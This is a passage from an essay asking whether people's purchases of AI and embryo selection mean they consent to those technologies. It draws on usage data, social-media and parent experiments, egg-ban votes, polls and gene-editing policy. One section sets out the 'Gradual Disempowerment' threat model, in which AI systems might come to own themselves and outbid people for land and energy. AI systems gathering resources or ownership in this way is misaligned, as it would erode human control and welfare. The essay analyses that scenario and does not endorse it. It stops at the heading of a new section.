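In about half of the conversations on Claude's ordinary app, people gave Claude a task to finish, and in most of the rest they worked on something with it. Businesses that connected Claude to their own software handed over the task 77% of the time. If AI companies concentrate on what businesses pay for, they will put more effort into machines that do a job unaided than into tools that help the person doing it. In the earlier care home example, that would favour the care machine over the software for care workers.

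That conclusion is tentative. Businesses may use the app for collaboration and the software connection for automation simply because each suits its purpose. Automating one task can also leave a worker with more time for others, and it is hard to separate what customers want from what AI does well.

The evidence has larger gaps. Someone in Kenya may use AI less than someone in Denmark because her electricity fails, because the model handles her language badly or because she has no use for it, and each reason would call for a different remedy. Nobody counts the products that investors turned down. People who would have preferred companies to build something else don't appear in the figures for use or spending, though some appear in opinion polls.

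Even so, spending on this scale rests on forecasts by a few rich companies, which expect to earn most of it back from businesses and from people in rich countries. Those customers' preferences probably guide development much more than those of the free users who outnumber them. Free users mostly get what the companies have built for paying customers, though it may still be very useful to them.

### If work stopped paying

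Most people's influence as customers depends on their wages. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), consumers do about 70% of the spending in the American economy, and workers' pay has made up around 60% of its output for over a century. In the paper's example, farmers, shippers and baristas who have never met a customer cooperate to bring her a cup of coffee because she has money, and she has money mainly because her own work is useful to somebody.

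Labour's share looks less stable in US Bureau of Labor Statistics data for nonfarm businesses. It was above 60% for most of the second half of the twentieth century, but had fallen to 53.8% by the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Most of that fall happened before useful chatbots existed, so AI cannot be the main cause.

Kulveit and colleagues worry that if AI could do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, firms that insisted on human staff and managers would lose business to firms that did not. Governments also tax wages and regulate working conditions, while AI labour faces few such costs. Workers would have less reason to train for jobs they expected AI to take, and employers less reason to train them, so the change would come sooner. People could no longer influence companies by striking, and their boycotts would matter less because they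 would have less to spend.

In the milder outcome they describe, people remain well off, perhaps better off than now, but account for a shrinking share of the economy. Markets increasingly serve AI-driven activity, such as building vast computing facilities for purposes unrelated to human needs. In the worse outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and ordinary people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy looks richer than ever.

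An economy could grow without serving households, since companies already buy a great deal from one another. A data centre operator can buy chips from a company that designs them with AI, and that company can rent computing power from the operator. Usually a household buys something at the end of the chain. But if the companies' owners always reinvested their profits, or if AI systems came to own themselves, as Kulveit and colleagues think some might, the chain could get very long before it reached a person buying something for their own use.

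Goldstein and Salib doubt that wages would collapse. If an AI system can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs, having it clean hotel rooms for $20 would be wasteful, so hotels might keep hiring people, and at higher wages than today. This holds as long as there is plenty of valuable work for AI and it is limited by resources that people don't need to live, such as chips. They accept that the effect would reverse if AI and people competed for the same scarce resources, as they do in Kulveit and colleagues' worse outcome.

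Their main reply is that governments can decide who has money to spend. If the state taxes the owners of AI and gives enough of the proceeds to ordinary people, those people remain the main customers even if machines do all the work, and companies have to make what their customers want.

A small example shows how much redistribution this would take. Suppose 100 people have a total income of $10 million a year. They earn $6 million in equal wages, and the other $4 million goes to the ten who own the companies. If AI then does all the work, the whole $10 million goes to the owners unless the government taxes it and shares the proceeds equally among all 100.

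| | Each non-owner has | Each owner has | Non-owners' share of spending power |
|---|---|---|---|
| With wages | $60,000 | $460,000 | 54% |
| No wages, no tax | $0 | $1,000,000 | 0% |
| No wages, 30% tax | $30,000 | $730,000 | 27% |
| No wages, 60% tax | $60,000 | $460,000 | 54% |
| No wages, 80% tax | $80,000 | $280,000 | 72% |

A 60% tax, equal to labour's old share of income, would leave everyone with the influence they had before. A higher tax would give ordinary people more influence over what companies make than they have ever had, so the end of paid work could make markets fairer. In that sense, Goldstein and Salib are right that nothing in the economics forces people out of the market.

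However, they expect the transfers because voters do not want to starve, and voters need much less money to avoid starving than to remain the main customers. Suppose AI also made this economy ten times larger and the government settled on a 30% tax. Each non-owner would then have $300,000, five times as much as before, but the non-owners' share of spending power would have halved. Nobody would have gone hungry and voters might be delighted, but this would be the start of Kulveit and colleagues' milder outcome.

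The two sides also disagree about whether governments would keep listening to voters. Kulveit and colleagues argue, much as Carvalho does, that a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent citizens whose work it no longer needs. Political scientists have made a similar argument about oil states. Goldstein and Salib reply that the theory of such states, which they take from the economist Hazem Beblawi, applies only when most of the money comes from abroad and only a few people are needed to collect it. In a Gulf monarchy, the state owns the oil and sells it to foreigners. If citizens owned the AI, the government would depend on them for taxes, and they could threaten to shut down production, much as workers can strike today. Goldstein and Salib also mention Norway, whose government has enormous oil revenues and still answers to its voters.

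Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil, which is encouraging for countries that are democracies when advanced AI arrives. But the AI's owners would be the ones who could threaten to shut down production, whereas today strikes give that power mostly to people who own very little. Goldstein and Salib answer that redistribution would let more people buy a share of the AI. This is plausible if the redistribution happens while those people still have the power to insist on it.

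Beblawi's conditions may also fit AI better than Goldstein and Salib suggest. The leading AI companies employ few people for their size and sell worldwide. If call centres in Manila and banks in Nairobi paid American companies for work their own staff used to do, much of the American government's revenue from AI would come from abroad, as a Gulf monarchy's oil revenue does.

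## Whether buying a technology means consenting to it

Even if ordinary people kept all their spending power, buying something might not mean agreeing to it. Some defenders of AI companies think it does. ChatGPT had 100 million active users two months after its launch, and these defenders argue that so many free choices amount to permission, since anyone who disliked what OpenAI was doing could have stayed away.

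Whether using a technology shows consent to it depends on what people would lose by doing without it. Philosophers have argued for centuries about a similar claim, that people consent to a government by living under it. John Locke held that even traveling on a country's roads amounts to tacit consent to its government. David Hume replied in 1748 that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep does not consent to the captain's authority by staying there, when his only way off is to jump into the sea.

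The Vox journalist Sigal Samuel (2024, *Objection 1*) rejects the argument that buying a technology means consenting to it, for three reasons. Consent normally means informed consent, and few users know much about AI's costs, such as the energy it consumes. People also use some products under pressure. Samuel, for example, is on the social network X only because journalists are expected to be there. Finally, someone who likes a translation app has not agreed to let anyone build a machine that outthinks everybody.

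Few people know how their fridge works, yet they consent to buying it, so ignorance alone doesn't rule out consent. A much stronger objection is that the consent is limited in scope. A subscriber pays for help with emails, and the company decides what else to build with the money. Economists can test whether people use technologies under pressure.

### Paying to leave together

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues measured this pressure for TikTok and Instagram in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. The 2024 version of the paper reports 371 users and 336 non-users in the TikTok experiment, and 235 users and 25 non-users in the Instagram experiment. For comparison, another 272 students answered the same questions about map apps.

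Users first said how much money they would need to give up their account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They then said how much they would need if the researchers had also offered the other participating students at their university money to quit. Finally, they chose between leaving things as they were and having all participating students, including themselves, quit for four weeks. The researchers said they would pay the others just enough to make up for losing their accounts. Students who wanted everyone to quit could show how strongly they felt by turning down money offered for keeping things as they were.

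The researchers told students that these choices could have real consequences. For example, a computer would pick a payment at random, and a student would receive it for quitting only if she had said she would accept that much. Asking for more than she really needed could therefore lose her a deal she wanted. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, give these results:

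| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment users needed if others were also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| The same, including non-users | $43 | $9 |
| Users who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |
| Non-users who would pay for everyone to quit | 83% | 56% |
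| Users who would prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |

The average user would pay $24 for a campus without TikTok. But if she quit alone, she would be $55 worse off than if she kept using it along with everyone else. So she keeps using TikTok, although she would prefer that nobody on campus did.

Economists usually measure a product's value to its buyers by *consumer surplus*, the most they would pay for it minus what they do pay. TikTok is free, so this method values it at $55 per user over the four weeks, the difference between −$24 and −$79. That figure measures what TikTok is worth to someone whose friends all use it, but not whether she is better off because TikTok exists. Similarly, when the front rows stand up at a concert, the people behind would pay to be allowed to stand too, even though everyone could see well if they all stayed seated.

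Bursztyn and his co-authors call this a *product market trap*. They asked users who would prefer a world without the platform why they stayed. The most common reason was fear of missing out, cited by 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok. A third of those on TikTok mentioned addiction, a different problem because it could keep someone on an app even if none of her friends used it. In a separate paper, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimate that addiction accounts for about a third of social media use, according to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—Understanding the costs of social media* (2026).

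### How far to trust the students

The participants were young, mostly female and unusually willing to give up their accounts. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users approached agreed to take part, and those who refused probably liked the platforms more. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused would have preferred a world without Instagram. Across both groups, roughly 47% of Instagram users preferred this.

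The measures also give different results. TikTok users were much more likely to pay for a month without it on campus than to want a world without it, so some may just have wanted a break. Instagram users were more likely to want a world without it than to pay for a month without it. The median Instagram user would have needed about $10 to agree to a shutdown, even though users would on average have paid for one. The experiment shows that many users are in a trap, but whether most are depends on the measure.

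A more serious problem is that the mass shutdown never took place. The researchers had said it would go ahead only if they recruited more than two-thirds of the students at a university, but the survey company's panel included only about 7% of undergraduates at the colleges in the sample. They admit that their wording came close to deception. Students in the Instagram group put the chance of recruiting enough people at 45% on average. Those who thought a shutdown was more likely were no less keen on one, which is somewhat reassuring.

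Only 5% of the students wanted a world without map apps, so they were not simply hostile to technology. Nozick might object that a student has no right to switch off a classmate's phone, however much she would pay to do it. That is a good objection to a ban, but it does not show that using a technology means consenting to it, because a person can have no right to stop something and still not have agreed to it.

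### Homework with AI

*Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern with AI. The researchers asked nearly 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and Britain about AI for schoolwork. In the main experiment, parents said how much they would pay for a three-month premium subscription, worth $60, depending on what share of other teenagers in their state used AI. When that share rose from 20% to 80%, the average amount parents would pay rose by about $11, or more than 60%.

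The researchers told all the parents that AI can improve students' writing while they are using it. They also told about half of the parents, chosen at random, about a study in which students who had used AI freely did nearly 20% worse when they took a test of quantitative reasoning without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on such skills, but offered about as much for the subscription as the others did. However, 57% of them said they would prefer a world in which no students were allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents.

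A company looking at its sales would have seen no sign of this change of mind. I think this is the best evidence against treating purchases of AI as consent, because the parents learned something that mattered to them and it did not affect what they would buy.

The question about a ban was hypothetical, though, and concerned only AI in schools. The warning was about unrestricted AI. The researchers mention evidence that AI tutors do little or no harm to later learning if they help students solve problems without giving them the answers. Some parents who favoured a ban might have accepted such a tutor.

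### The eggs Californians bought

In 2008, 63% of California's voters supported a ban on small cages for egg-laying hens. At the time, 90–95% of the eggs Californians bought came from such cages, according to Lusk's *Why don't people vote like they shop*. In supermarket data cited by NC State (2022), the share of cage-free eggs was higher, at 14%, but still far below the share of the vote.

WATTAgNet's *Do voters know the increased cost of cage free eggs* points out that 94% of American households buy eggs, so people who voted for the ban but did not eat eggs cannot explain much of the gap. Shoppers may instead have misread the label and thought they were already buying cage-free eggs.

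*An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk, Norwood and Tonsor, 2019) describes a laboratory study of this puzzle that used real food and real money. People first chose a snack from a selection that included some made with eggs from caged hens, then voted on whether to ban the snacks made with those eggs. Even in this setting, some people voted to ban the kind of snack they had just chosen.

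The team varied the experiment to test several explanations, but none received strong support, according to *Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*, a thesis on the work. Other economists have since interpreted the published results as some evidence that shoppers are mistaken about what they buy, and some evidence of a bandwagon effect.

Many voters may not have been confused. Buchanan noted that a voter knows she is choosing for everyone, and that can change her decision. NC State reports that 40 million Californians eat about 300 eggs each a year, roughly what one hen lays. Suppose cage-free eggs cost $1 more a dozen. A shopper who switches pays $25 more a year to improve the life of about one hen. If everyone has to switch, she still pays $25, but about 40 million hens benefit. Someone who would give $5 a year for one hen's comfort should therefore not switch on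 her own, but should vote to make everyone switch.

That makes her vote consistent, but the ban also applies to people who would rather have cheap eggs. Farmers have reason to complain too. Lusk's *Why don't we vote like we shop?* describes the ban as an "unfunded mandate", because voters required farmers to pay for improvements that shoppers had been unwilling to pay for.

### Consumers and citizens

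The vote would not have surprised the philosopher Mark Sagoff. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he describes asking his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few of them expected to go hiking there and many would have enjoyed the resort, but nearly all thought nobody should build it.

Sagoff concludes that people have two kinds of preference. As consumers they consider what they want for themselves, and as citizens they judge what their community ought to do. Because these judgements can be mistaken and people support them with reasons, he thinks it makes no sense to measure them by willingness to pay. Similarly, a court does not decide guilt by asking which side would pay more for the verdict.

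Many economists reply that votes are weak evidence of what people are willing to pay for. Suppose the ban on cages would cost a voter $25 a year, and her ballot has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result. Voting for the ban costs her an average of 0.0025 cents a year. If it makes her feel even slightly virtuous, she may vote for the ban even though she would hate to pay the $25. The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky developed this idea in 1993, comparing voters to fans who cheer for a team without expecting to affect the score.

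This is a serious problem for Sagoff, because a citizen's judgement is worth less if she has had no reason to think carefully. But a tiny chance of deciding the result does not bias someone who cares only about the outcome, since it shrinks the benefits and costs she expects in the same proportion. The bias comes from the pleasure of cheering, and nobody knows how strong that pleasure is. California's voters also had a chance to reconsider, and in 2018, three years after the earlier rules took effect, they approved a stricter law by a similar margin.

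The same objection applies to purchases. One ballot rarely decides an election, and one subscription has even less influence on whether anyone builds superintelligence. A person who cancels ChatGPT loses a useful tool and has almost no effect on the future of AI. If she keeps paying, that is good evidence that she finds the tool useful, but almost no evidence about whether she wants superintelligence to be built.

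### A billion users and a worried public

TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* reports that ChatGPT's app has more than a billion monthly users. It also reports a Pew survey in which 49% of American adults said they used chatbots. In that survey, 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, and 40% expected a negative one.

In a poll published in October 2026 by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who expects to see driverless trucks on his local motorway, said, "I really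 don't have anything I can do to control it."

Some American adults must both use language models and think AI is moving too fast. Rainie and Anderson (2026) report in *Human Purpose in Peril* that 65% of American adults surveyed in May 2026 had used a language model in the past week. Even if every non-user were among the 64% who think AI is moving too fast, 29% of adults would still be users who think so. With Pew's lower figure for use, it would be 13%. The true overlap is probably larger, since it is unlikely that every non-user thinks AI is moving too fast.

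People can like a product and still dislike how often new versions come out. When Bursztyn and his co-authors on the social media study surveyed 500 Americans about other goods, 91% of iPhone owners said they would rather Apple released a new model every two years than every year.

Some people would go further than slowing down. In a YouGov poll, 42% of British adults said they would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could, and another 22% were undecided, according to TechRadar's *Nearly half of us wish we could just click our fingers*. Among people aged 18 to 24, who may be some of its heaviest users, 55% said they would get rid of it. This looks like the social media trap, but the poll does not show why people felt this way, and they did not have to give anything up to say so.

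Fewer polls cover superintelligence itself. In September 2023, 63% of American voters said regulation should aim to prevent it, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*. In an October 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, 64% of American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Both polls came from organisations that campaign for tighter control of AI, which may have affected the wording. The 64% also includes both people who want proof of safety first and people who would refuse superintelligence even with that proof.

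Other polls make a complete ban look less popular. A September survey of 2,051 adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted AI to slow down but very few wanted to stop it altogether. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. A government could not easily satisfy both wishes unless China slowed down as well.

Daniel Colson runs the AI Policy Institute, which commissioned the 2023 poll. He told Samuel that policymakers should ask voters what direction they want society to take, not how to solve specific problems. That is a sensible way to read these surveys, which give good evidence that many people who use AI have not endorsed the way companies are developing it. They give much weaker evidence about what people would choose if they had to accept the drawbacks of a slowdown, such as later cures for diseases.

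### What a fair test would ask

Consent has "a subject, scope and duration", according to an article from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre. Someone who lends a car for an errand has not authorised every other journey, and can ask for it back. Subscribing to a chatbot meets this standard fairly well as consent to the chatbot, because the customer knows roughly what she is getting and can cancel. It does not count as consent to superintelligence, because she did not agree to buy that and cancelling would not stop it.

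A fair test must therefore ask people about the technology they would be living with, and include people who never buy it. For example, a state that wanted to know whether parents consented to unrestricted AI in schools could ask parents in 200 school districts to choose between a year with it and a year without it. Supporters and opponents would first agree on a short account of the benefits and risks, since the experiment with parents showed how much one extra piece of information can matter.

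The state would then pick 20 districts at random and do what most parents in each had chosen. Parents would know that their answers might count, and nobody who said no would have to be the only parent keeping her child away from AI. Each parent, rich or poor, would have one vote and could change it after a year.

The ballot should also state what people would give up with each choice. Faunalytics' *Are Consumers Willing To Give Up Animal Welfare Regulations?* describes a survey that did this for eggs. It asked residents of California, Massachusetts and Nevada how much they would have to save before they would vote to lift their state's ban on caged eggs. For AI in schools, saying no might mean that some children take longer to learn to write.

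Even this test would measure only a majority's consent, and a yes would cover one year of AI in those schools, not whatever the companies built next.

Consent to superintelligence would be much harder to test. No state could try it in 20 districts for a year, and people might not be able to withdraw their consent afterwards. They would also need to know what they were agreeing to. Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* notes that informed consent is already difficult in medical studies that use AI, because researchers cannot fully explain how the software reaches its conclusions. Voters deciding whether to accept the risks of superintelligence would want to know how large those risks are, and its developers disagree about this.

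## Whether parents' separate choices should shape human intelligence

Embryo selection, unlike superintelligence, can be tried one family at a time, and parents are already doing so. A few hundred have paid American companies to rank their embryos, in some cases by predicted intelligence. No government planned this, which Nozick would have counted in its favour.

Robert Nozick proposed a "genetic supermarket" in a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He complained that biologists kept asking what sorts of people there should be and who would control the process. He suggested that they instead fill parents' orders, within certain moral limits, so that nobody would make a central decision about the future human type.

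### Parents instead of planners

Governments have made such decisions before. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people whom officials judged unfit to have children. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 and murdered disabled people on a huge scale. The philosopher Peter Singer, in *Shopping at the Genetic Supermarket*, sees no comparison between these policies and a couple's own choice to have a test.

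The philosopher Jonathan Glover pointed out in *What Sort of People Should There Be?* (1984) that even a kind planner would have a narrow outlook. Scientists who wrote about improving the species put great emphasis on intelligence, and a committee of businessmen, trade unionists and a clergyman might do no better. The whole next generation might lack whatever the planners overlooked. Parents have narrow outlooks too, but they may make different mistakes from one another.

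The legal scholar Colin Gavaghan defends the genetic supermarket on grounds that people who reject Nozick's theory of property can accept. In *Off-The-Peg Offspring in the Genetic Supermarket* (1998), he starts from John Stuart Mill's principle that the state should leave people alone unless it is preventing some greater harm. He then asks whom embryo selection harms. He argues that an eight-cell embryo is not conscious, so nothing matters to it, and that the children the discarded embryos might have become never exist, so they can't suffer.

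A child born after embryo selection may have to live with heavy expectations. But if her parents had not selected, they would have had a different child, so selection makes her worse off only if her life is worse than no life at all. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*. It counters many objections to embryo selection but applies much less to gene editing, because an embryo that a scientist damages could otherwise have become a healthy child.

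Gavaghan takes the interests of disabled people more seriously. If fewer children are born with a condition, those who have it may lose political influence. He replies that the same is true of people disabled by the drug thalidomide, and nobody would prescribe it again to keep up their numbers. Some disabled people also find the tests insulting. Gavaghan answers that an official list of conditions serious enough to screen for, like Britain's, is more insulting, because it seems to express the judgement of society as a whole rather than that of one parent. Asscher (2008) admires this reply in a review of Gavaghan's book *Defending the Genetic Supermarket*.

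These are good answers to anyone who asks whom a particular couple's choice harms, but they are less helpful if the harm appears only when many couples make the same choice.

### What the companies sell

Orchid, a Californian company, scores embryos only for disease. Herasight also predicts height, longevity and IQ, and Nucleus Genomics adds eye colour, baldness, acne and left-handedness, according to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026). Orchid charges $2,500 an embryo on top of IVF, which starts at about $15,000 a cycle, as the journalist Brigida D'Agostino reports in *Optimized Offspring*. Nucleus sells IVF and screening together for about $40,000, nearly half the median American household's yearly income.

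In September 2026 Nucleus announced a model that it said could find a gap of 14 IQ points between the best and worst of ten embryos. Few parents would have picked the worst one, so it is fairer to compare the best embryo with an average one. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that the company's white paper puts that gain at about 7 points with ten embryos and about 5 with five. In 2019 researchers had estimated in *Cell* that the gains would be about 3 points with ten embryos and about 2.5 with five.

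The figure of 7 points can be checked. If brothers' and sisters' IQs are correlated at 0.5, a common estimate, they vary around the family average with a standard deviation of about 10.6 points. Nucleus says its score accounts for about 19% of the variance between siblings. The best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so:

gain = 1.54 × 10.6 × √0.19 ≈ 7.1 points

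The score does not explain the other 81% of the variance. On these assumptions, about one in four children chosen from ten embryos would still be less intelligent than the couple's average child would have been without selection.

The gain will also be smaller if the best embryo fails to implant. Nucleus tested its score on siblings of European ancestry, and Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* warns that such scores work poorly for people missing from the data used to build them. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that doctors should not yet use this kind of screening. A week before Nucleus launched its model, the advertising industry's watchdog recommended that the company stop implying it could accurately identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal.

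A couple who choose one embryo out of ten can't tell from experience whether the intelligence score they relied on was any good, because they will never see how the other nine would have turned out. A company could therefore sell a useless score and still have satisfied customers for decades. James Buchanan observed that a buyer, unlike a voter, knows what she will get. That does not hold here, and competition will be slow to drive out bad products.

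Many buyers are thinking mainly about illness. NPR interviewed Christian Ward, a tax accountant in Las Vegas who has type 1 diabetes and doesn't want to pass it on. Max Reilly, a Canadian customer of Herasight, worries most about Alzheimer's disease, but he and his wife would also like the smartest children possible. The companies say they have scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and that dozens or perhaps hundreds of babies have resulted. About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year, so the effect on the population is still negligible. Nucleus's founder, Kian Sadeghi, wants that to change, and calls screening "a mass-market product" in Al Majalla's *How much would you pay for a smarter baby?*

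### When separate choices converge

Nozick wondered whether parents' choices would converge on a few types of person, but he did not answer the question. Where parents have had accurate tests, they have often made the same choice. D'Agostino reports that the number of children born with Down's syndrome in Denmark halved after the country offered every pregnant woman free screening for it in 2004. The Chinese government limited most families to one child but never told them to prefer boys, and so many chose a son that the country now has over 30 million more men than women.

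Nozick hoped that an unbalanced sex ratio might correct itself. Parents could subscribe to a service that told them which sex was in short supply, or a charity could pay bonuses for the rarer one. He also accepted that a government could require a certain ratio. South Korea gives him some support, since its ratio at birth reached about 116 boys to 100 girls in 1990 and was back to normal by around 2007. But the correction took most of a generation, during which attitudes to daughters changed a great deal, and the government had banned doctors from revealing a baby's sex before birth.

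Intelligence scores could produce convergence in another way. The "IQ" that Nucleus predicts is performance on one verbal and numerical reasoning test, which volunteers took for a British medical database. If most parents used that score, they would be selecting for whatever the test measures. Glover feared that parents who chose for ability might produce a generation with little humour or warmth, because nobody had thought about those qualities. A few companies' choice of test would then have had a similar effect to a committee deciding on that kind of person.

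### Height, immunity and ways of thinking

In *Stocking the Genetic Supermarket*, Gyngell and Douglas (2014) assume that every parent wants only what is best for her own child, and ask when these parents' choices would leave all their children worse off.

Taller men tend to earn more and to be happier. But these benefits come from being taller than other people, so they would cancel out if every family selected for height. Each family would still have a reason to do it, since a boy whose parents refused would be shorter than his classmates. Everybody would then pay for the selection, as well as for more food and larger buildings. Gyngell and Douglas think this race would be limited, because height does not seem to make women happier in itself, and very tall people have more heart trouble.

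Parents choosing their children's immunity genes separately would tend to make the same choice. One variant of a gene called DARC protects people against malaria but seems to make them more vulnerable to HIV. Suppose 3% of a population catch malaria and 5% catch HIV. A careful parent would choose protection against HIV. If all parents did so, nobody would have the variant's protection against malaria, and an epidemic could overwhelm hospitals. A mixture of the two variants would be safer for the population, but no single family would have a reason to choose the one that protects against malaria.

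Gyngell and Douglas also worry that parents' choices could reduce the variety in how people think. They cite research in which groups solved hard problems better when their members approached them differently, and this variety sometimes mattered more than the members' individual ability. Most parents want happy children, so they might select against genes that make depression or introversion more likely. Those genes may also contribute to analytical skill or an unusual point of view. This is the most speculative of the three cases because it depends on uncertain links between genes, moods and problem solving.

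They do not apply the argument to IQ, which is only partly like height. A place at a famous university goes to one applicant instead of another, so if every applicant became cleverer, the same number would still be turned away. But if cleverer people discovered more medicines, everyone could benefit. The case for restricting selection for intelligence therefore depends on how much of the value of intelligence comes from outdoing other people, which nobody has measured well.

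One objection to government restrictions is that parents have a right to decide their children's genes. Gyngell and Douglas answer that children are not property, and that parents' rights over their upbringing already have limits, such as compulsory schooling. The philosopher John Harris would allow restrictions only where harms are "real and present, not future and speculative". But the state would surely stop a parent from giving a child a poison that kills one time in a hundred, or one that takes years to work. The small risk added by each family does not rule out restrictions either, since governments ban people from burning household waste even though one bonfire hardly affects the air.

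They conclude that the state may restrict a choice that would cause serious collective harm, but that it may never have strong enough evidence to do so for a particular trait. It doesn't have that evidence for intelligence now. Glover's preferred version of the supermarket suits this uncertainty, because parents would take the initiative and elected governments would only rule out certain choices.

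### Beauty and brains for those who can pay

Singer accepts the point about height and also fears a loss of variety, but he thinks the strongest objection is unequal access. Rich parents already buy their children better schooling. If they could also buy better genes, those children would start further ahead and could pass the advantage on to their own children. A partner at Founders Fund, which has invested in Nucleus, has said that embryo selection will one day be "the trust fund".

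A small gain in average IQ can greatly increase a group's share of the highest scorers. Suppose a tenth of families used selection to raise their children's IQ by an average of 5 points, and their children were otherwise like everyone else's. About 4.8% of the selected children would score above 130, compared with 2.3% of the others, so the selected children would make up about 19% of everyone above 130. With the 2.5-point gain that researchers estimated in 2019, they would make up about 14%.

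The anthropologist Joseph Henrich told D'Agostino that selection would not have lasting genetic effects unless rich people had children only with one another. This makes a permanent genetic upper class seem less likely, but it does not help an unselected child competing with selected ones for a university place.

Singer doubts that a ban on selection would work. When some American states tried to stop surrogacy, couples went to other states. A poor country could earn money by serving foreign parents, and a rich one might encourage selection to get ahead of its competitors. He therefore concludes that the state should help pay for selection. If it could not afford to do so for everybody, it could run a free lottery, an idea he takes from Maxwell Mehlman and Jeffrey Botkin, and fund it with a tax on parents who buy selection. At a rate of 25%, four paying families would fund one winner.

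This would share the advantage more fairly, but where the advantage consists of outdoing others, it would make the race worse.

### Children who go out of date

Robert Sparrow thinks even the winners of such a race might regret it. In *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, Sparrow (2015) asks what would happen if enhanced children became outdated as phones do. People can replace an old phone, but they cannot start life again as a different embryo. If the technology improved quickly, someone might outperform older colleagues for two or three years in her early twenties, then spend the rest of her life falling behind younger ones. Parents would never find a good time to have a child, because by waiting they could always have a more enhanced one. Sparrow argues that people might reasonably buy enhancements while wishing that nobody could, much as many students in the social media experiment used apps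 they would rather did not exist.

Sparrow's argument is broader than the one about height. Living longer or thinking more clearly is good in itself, but people who chose these things for their own sake would still have to compete with those born later. *Yesterday's Child* (Sparrow, 2019) adds that enhanced children might see themselves as products, with genes that later parents had rejected.

Sparrow acknowledges that all this depends on rapid progress, and that a slow decline over three or four decades would be much like ordinary ageing. Embryo selection has been closer to the slow case. Even if Nucleus's figures are right, the expected gain from five embryos rose by only about 2.5 points in seven years. The possible gain is also limited. Nucleus says its score captures about 62% of the effect of common genetic variants on cognitive ability, so a perfect score would raise the expected gain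 from ten embryos only from 7.1 points to about 9 (7.1 ÷ √0.62).

Other technologies could remove that limit. If scientists learned to grow eggs in a laboratory and a couple could choose from 1,000 embryos, the best would be about 15 points above average by the same calculation. Editing could go further, because it can introduce DNA that neither parent has.

### How scientists and states held back gene editing

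In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. This was *heritable editing*, meaning the girls could pass the changes on to their children. He had altered the gene CCR5, but the twins did not get the mutation he intended. Gyngell and Douglas had used CCR5 as an example four years earlier, because losing the gene's normal function might make people more vulnerable to other infections.

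The news broke on the eve of an international summit on gene editing in Hong Kong, and the organisers called the work irresponsible. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including some who had helped invent the editing technique, called in *Nature* for a moratorium. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison under a law that did not directly mention editing, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues reported that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable editing, and that none expressly allowed it. A World Health Organization committee published recommendations on oversight in 2021.

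Each year the United States Congress uses the federal budget to forbid the Food and Drug Administration to accept applications for trials involving edited embryos. Embryo selection is much freer in the United States, which has no national regulator like Britain's to approve or ban particular procedures. Britain, Germany and France do not allow clinics to select embryos by polygenic score, according to Live Science, although there are loopholes. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that British couples were requesting their embryos' genetic data and sending it to Herasight for ranking.

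Humanity has, for now, made something like a collective decision not to edit its descendants, without a world government or vote. Scientists raised the alarm, officials and professional societies wrote guidelines, and national governments made the rules. Neither Britain nor Germany has joined the only binding treaty on the subject, a 1997 European convention, because Britain found it too strict and Germany found it too lax. Ordinary people mostly took part through their legislators, in countries that elect them. In 2022, 17 of the 21 members of a British citizens' jury, all of whom had experience of genetic conditions, wanted the government to consider allowing editing for serious diseases. The people with the most direct stake were therefore open to looser rules than most countries have.

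The decision may also be less firm than it looks. According to *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement*, people condemned He's experiment mainly because it was risky and unnecessary, and was done with poor consent and no oversight. All of these objections would weaken if editing became safe and well regulated. In June 2026 researchers at Columbia University reported editing early embryos with far less damage than before, though they said the method was not ready for use in reproduction. Nucleus's chief clinical officer was a co-author.

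Preventive, a start-up that Sam Altman has backed, is working on embryo editing and has considered the United Arab Emirates as a location. It says it wants to prevent serious hereditary disease and will not treat patients until the method is safe. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, began with similar aims in 2025. That year a group of gene-therapy societies called for a worldwide moratorium. The law professor Henry Greely told D'Agostino that a facility for a few edits might cost only a couple of million dollars, and that enforceable international regulation was "almost impossible". Where the law doesn't apply, he sees few deterrents besides condemnation and ostracism. Those have worked fairly well on scientists who care about their reputations, but they might not stop a company with rich customers and a friendly host country.

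### Parents and AI developers

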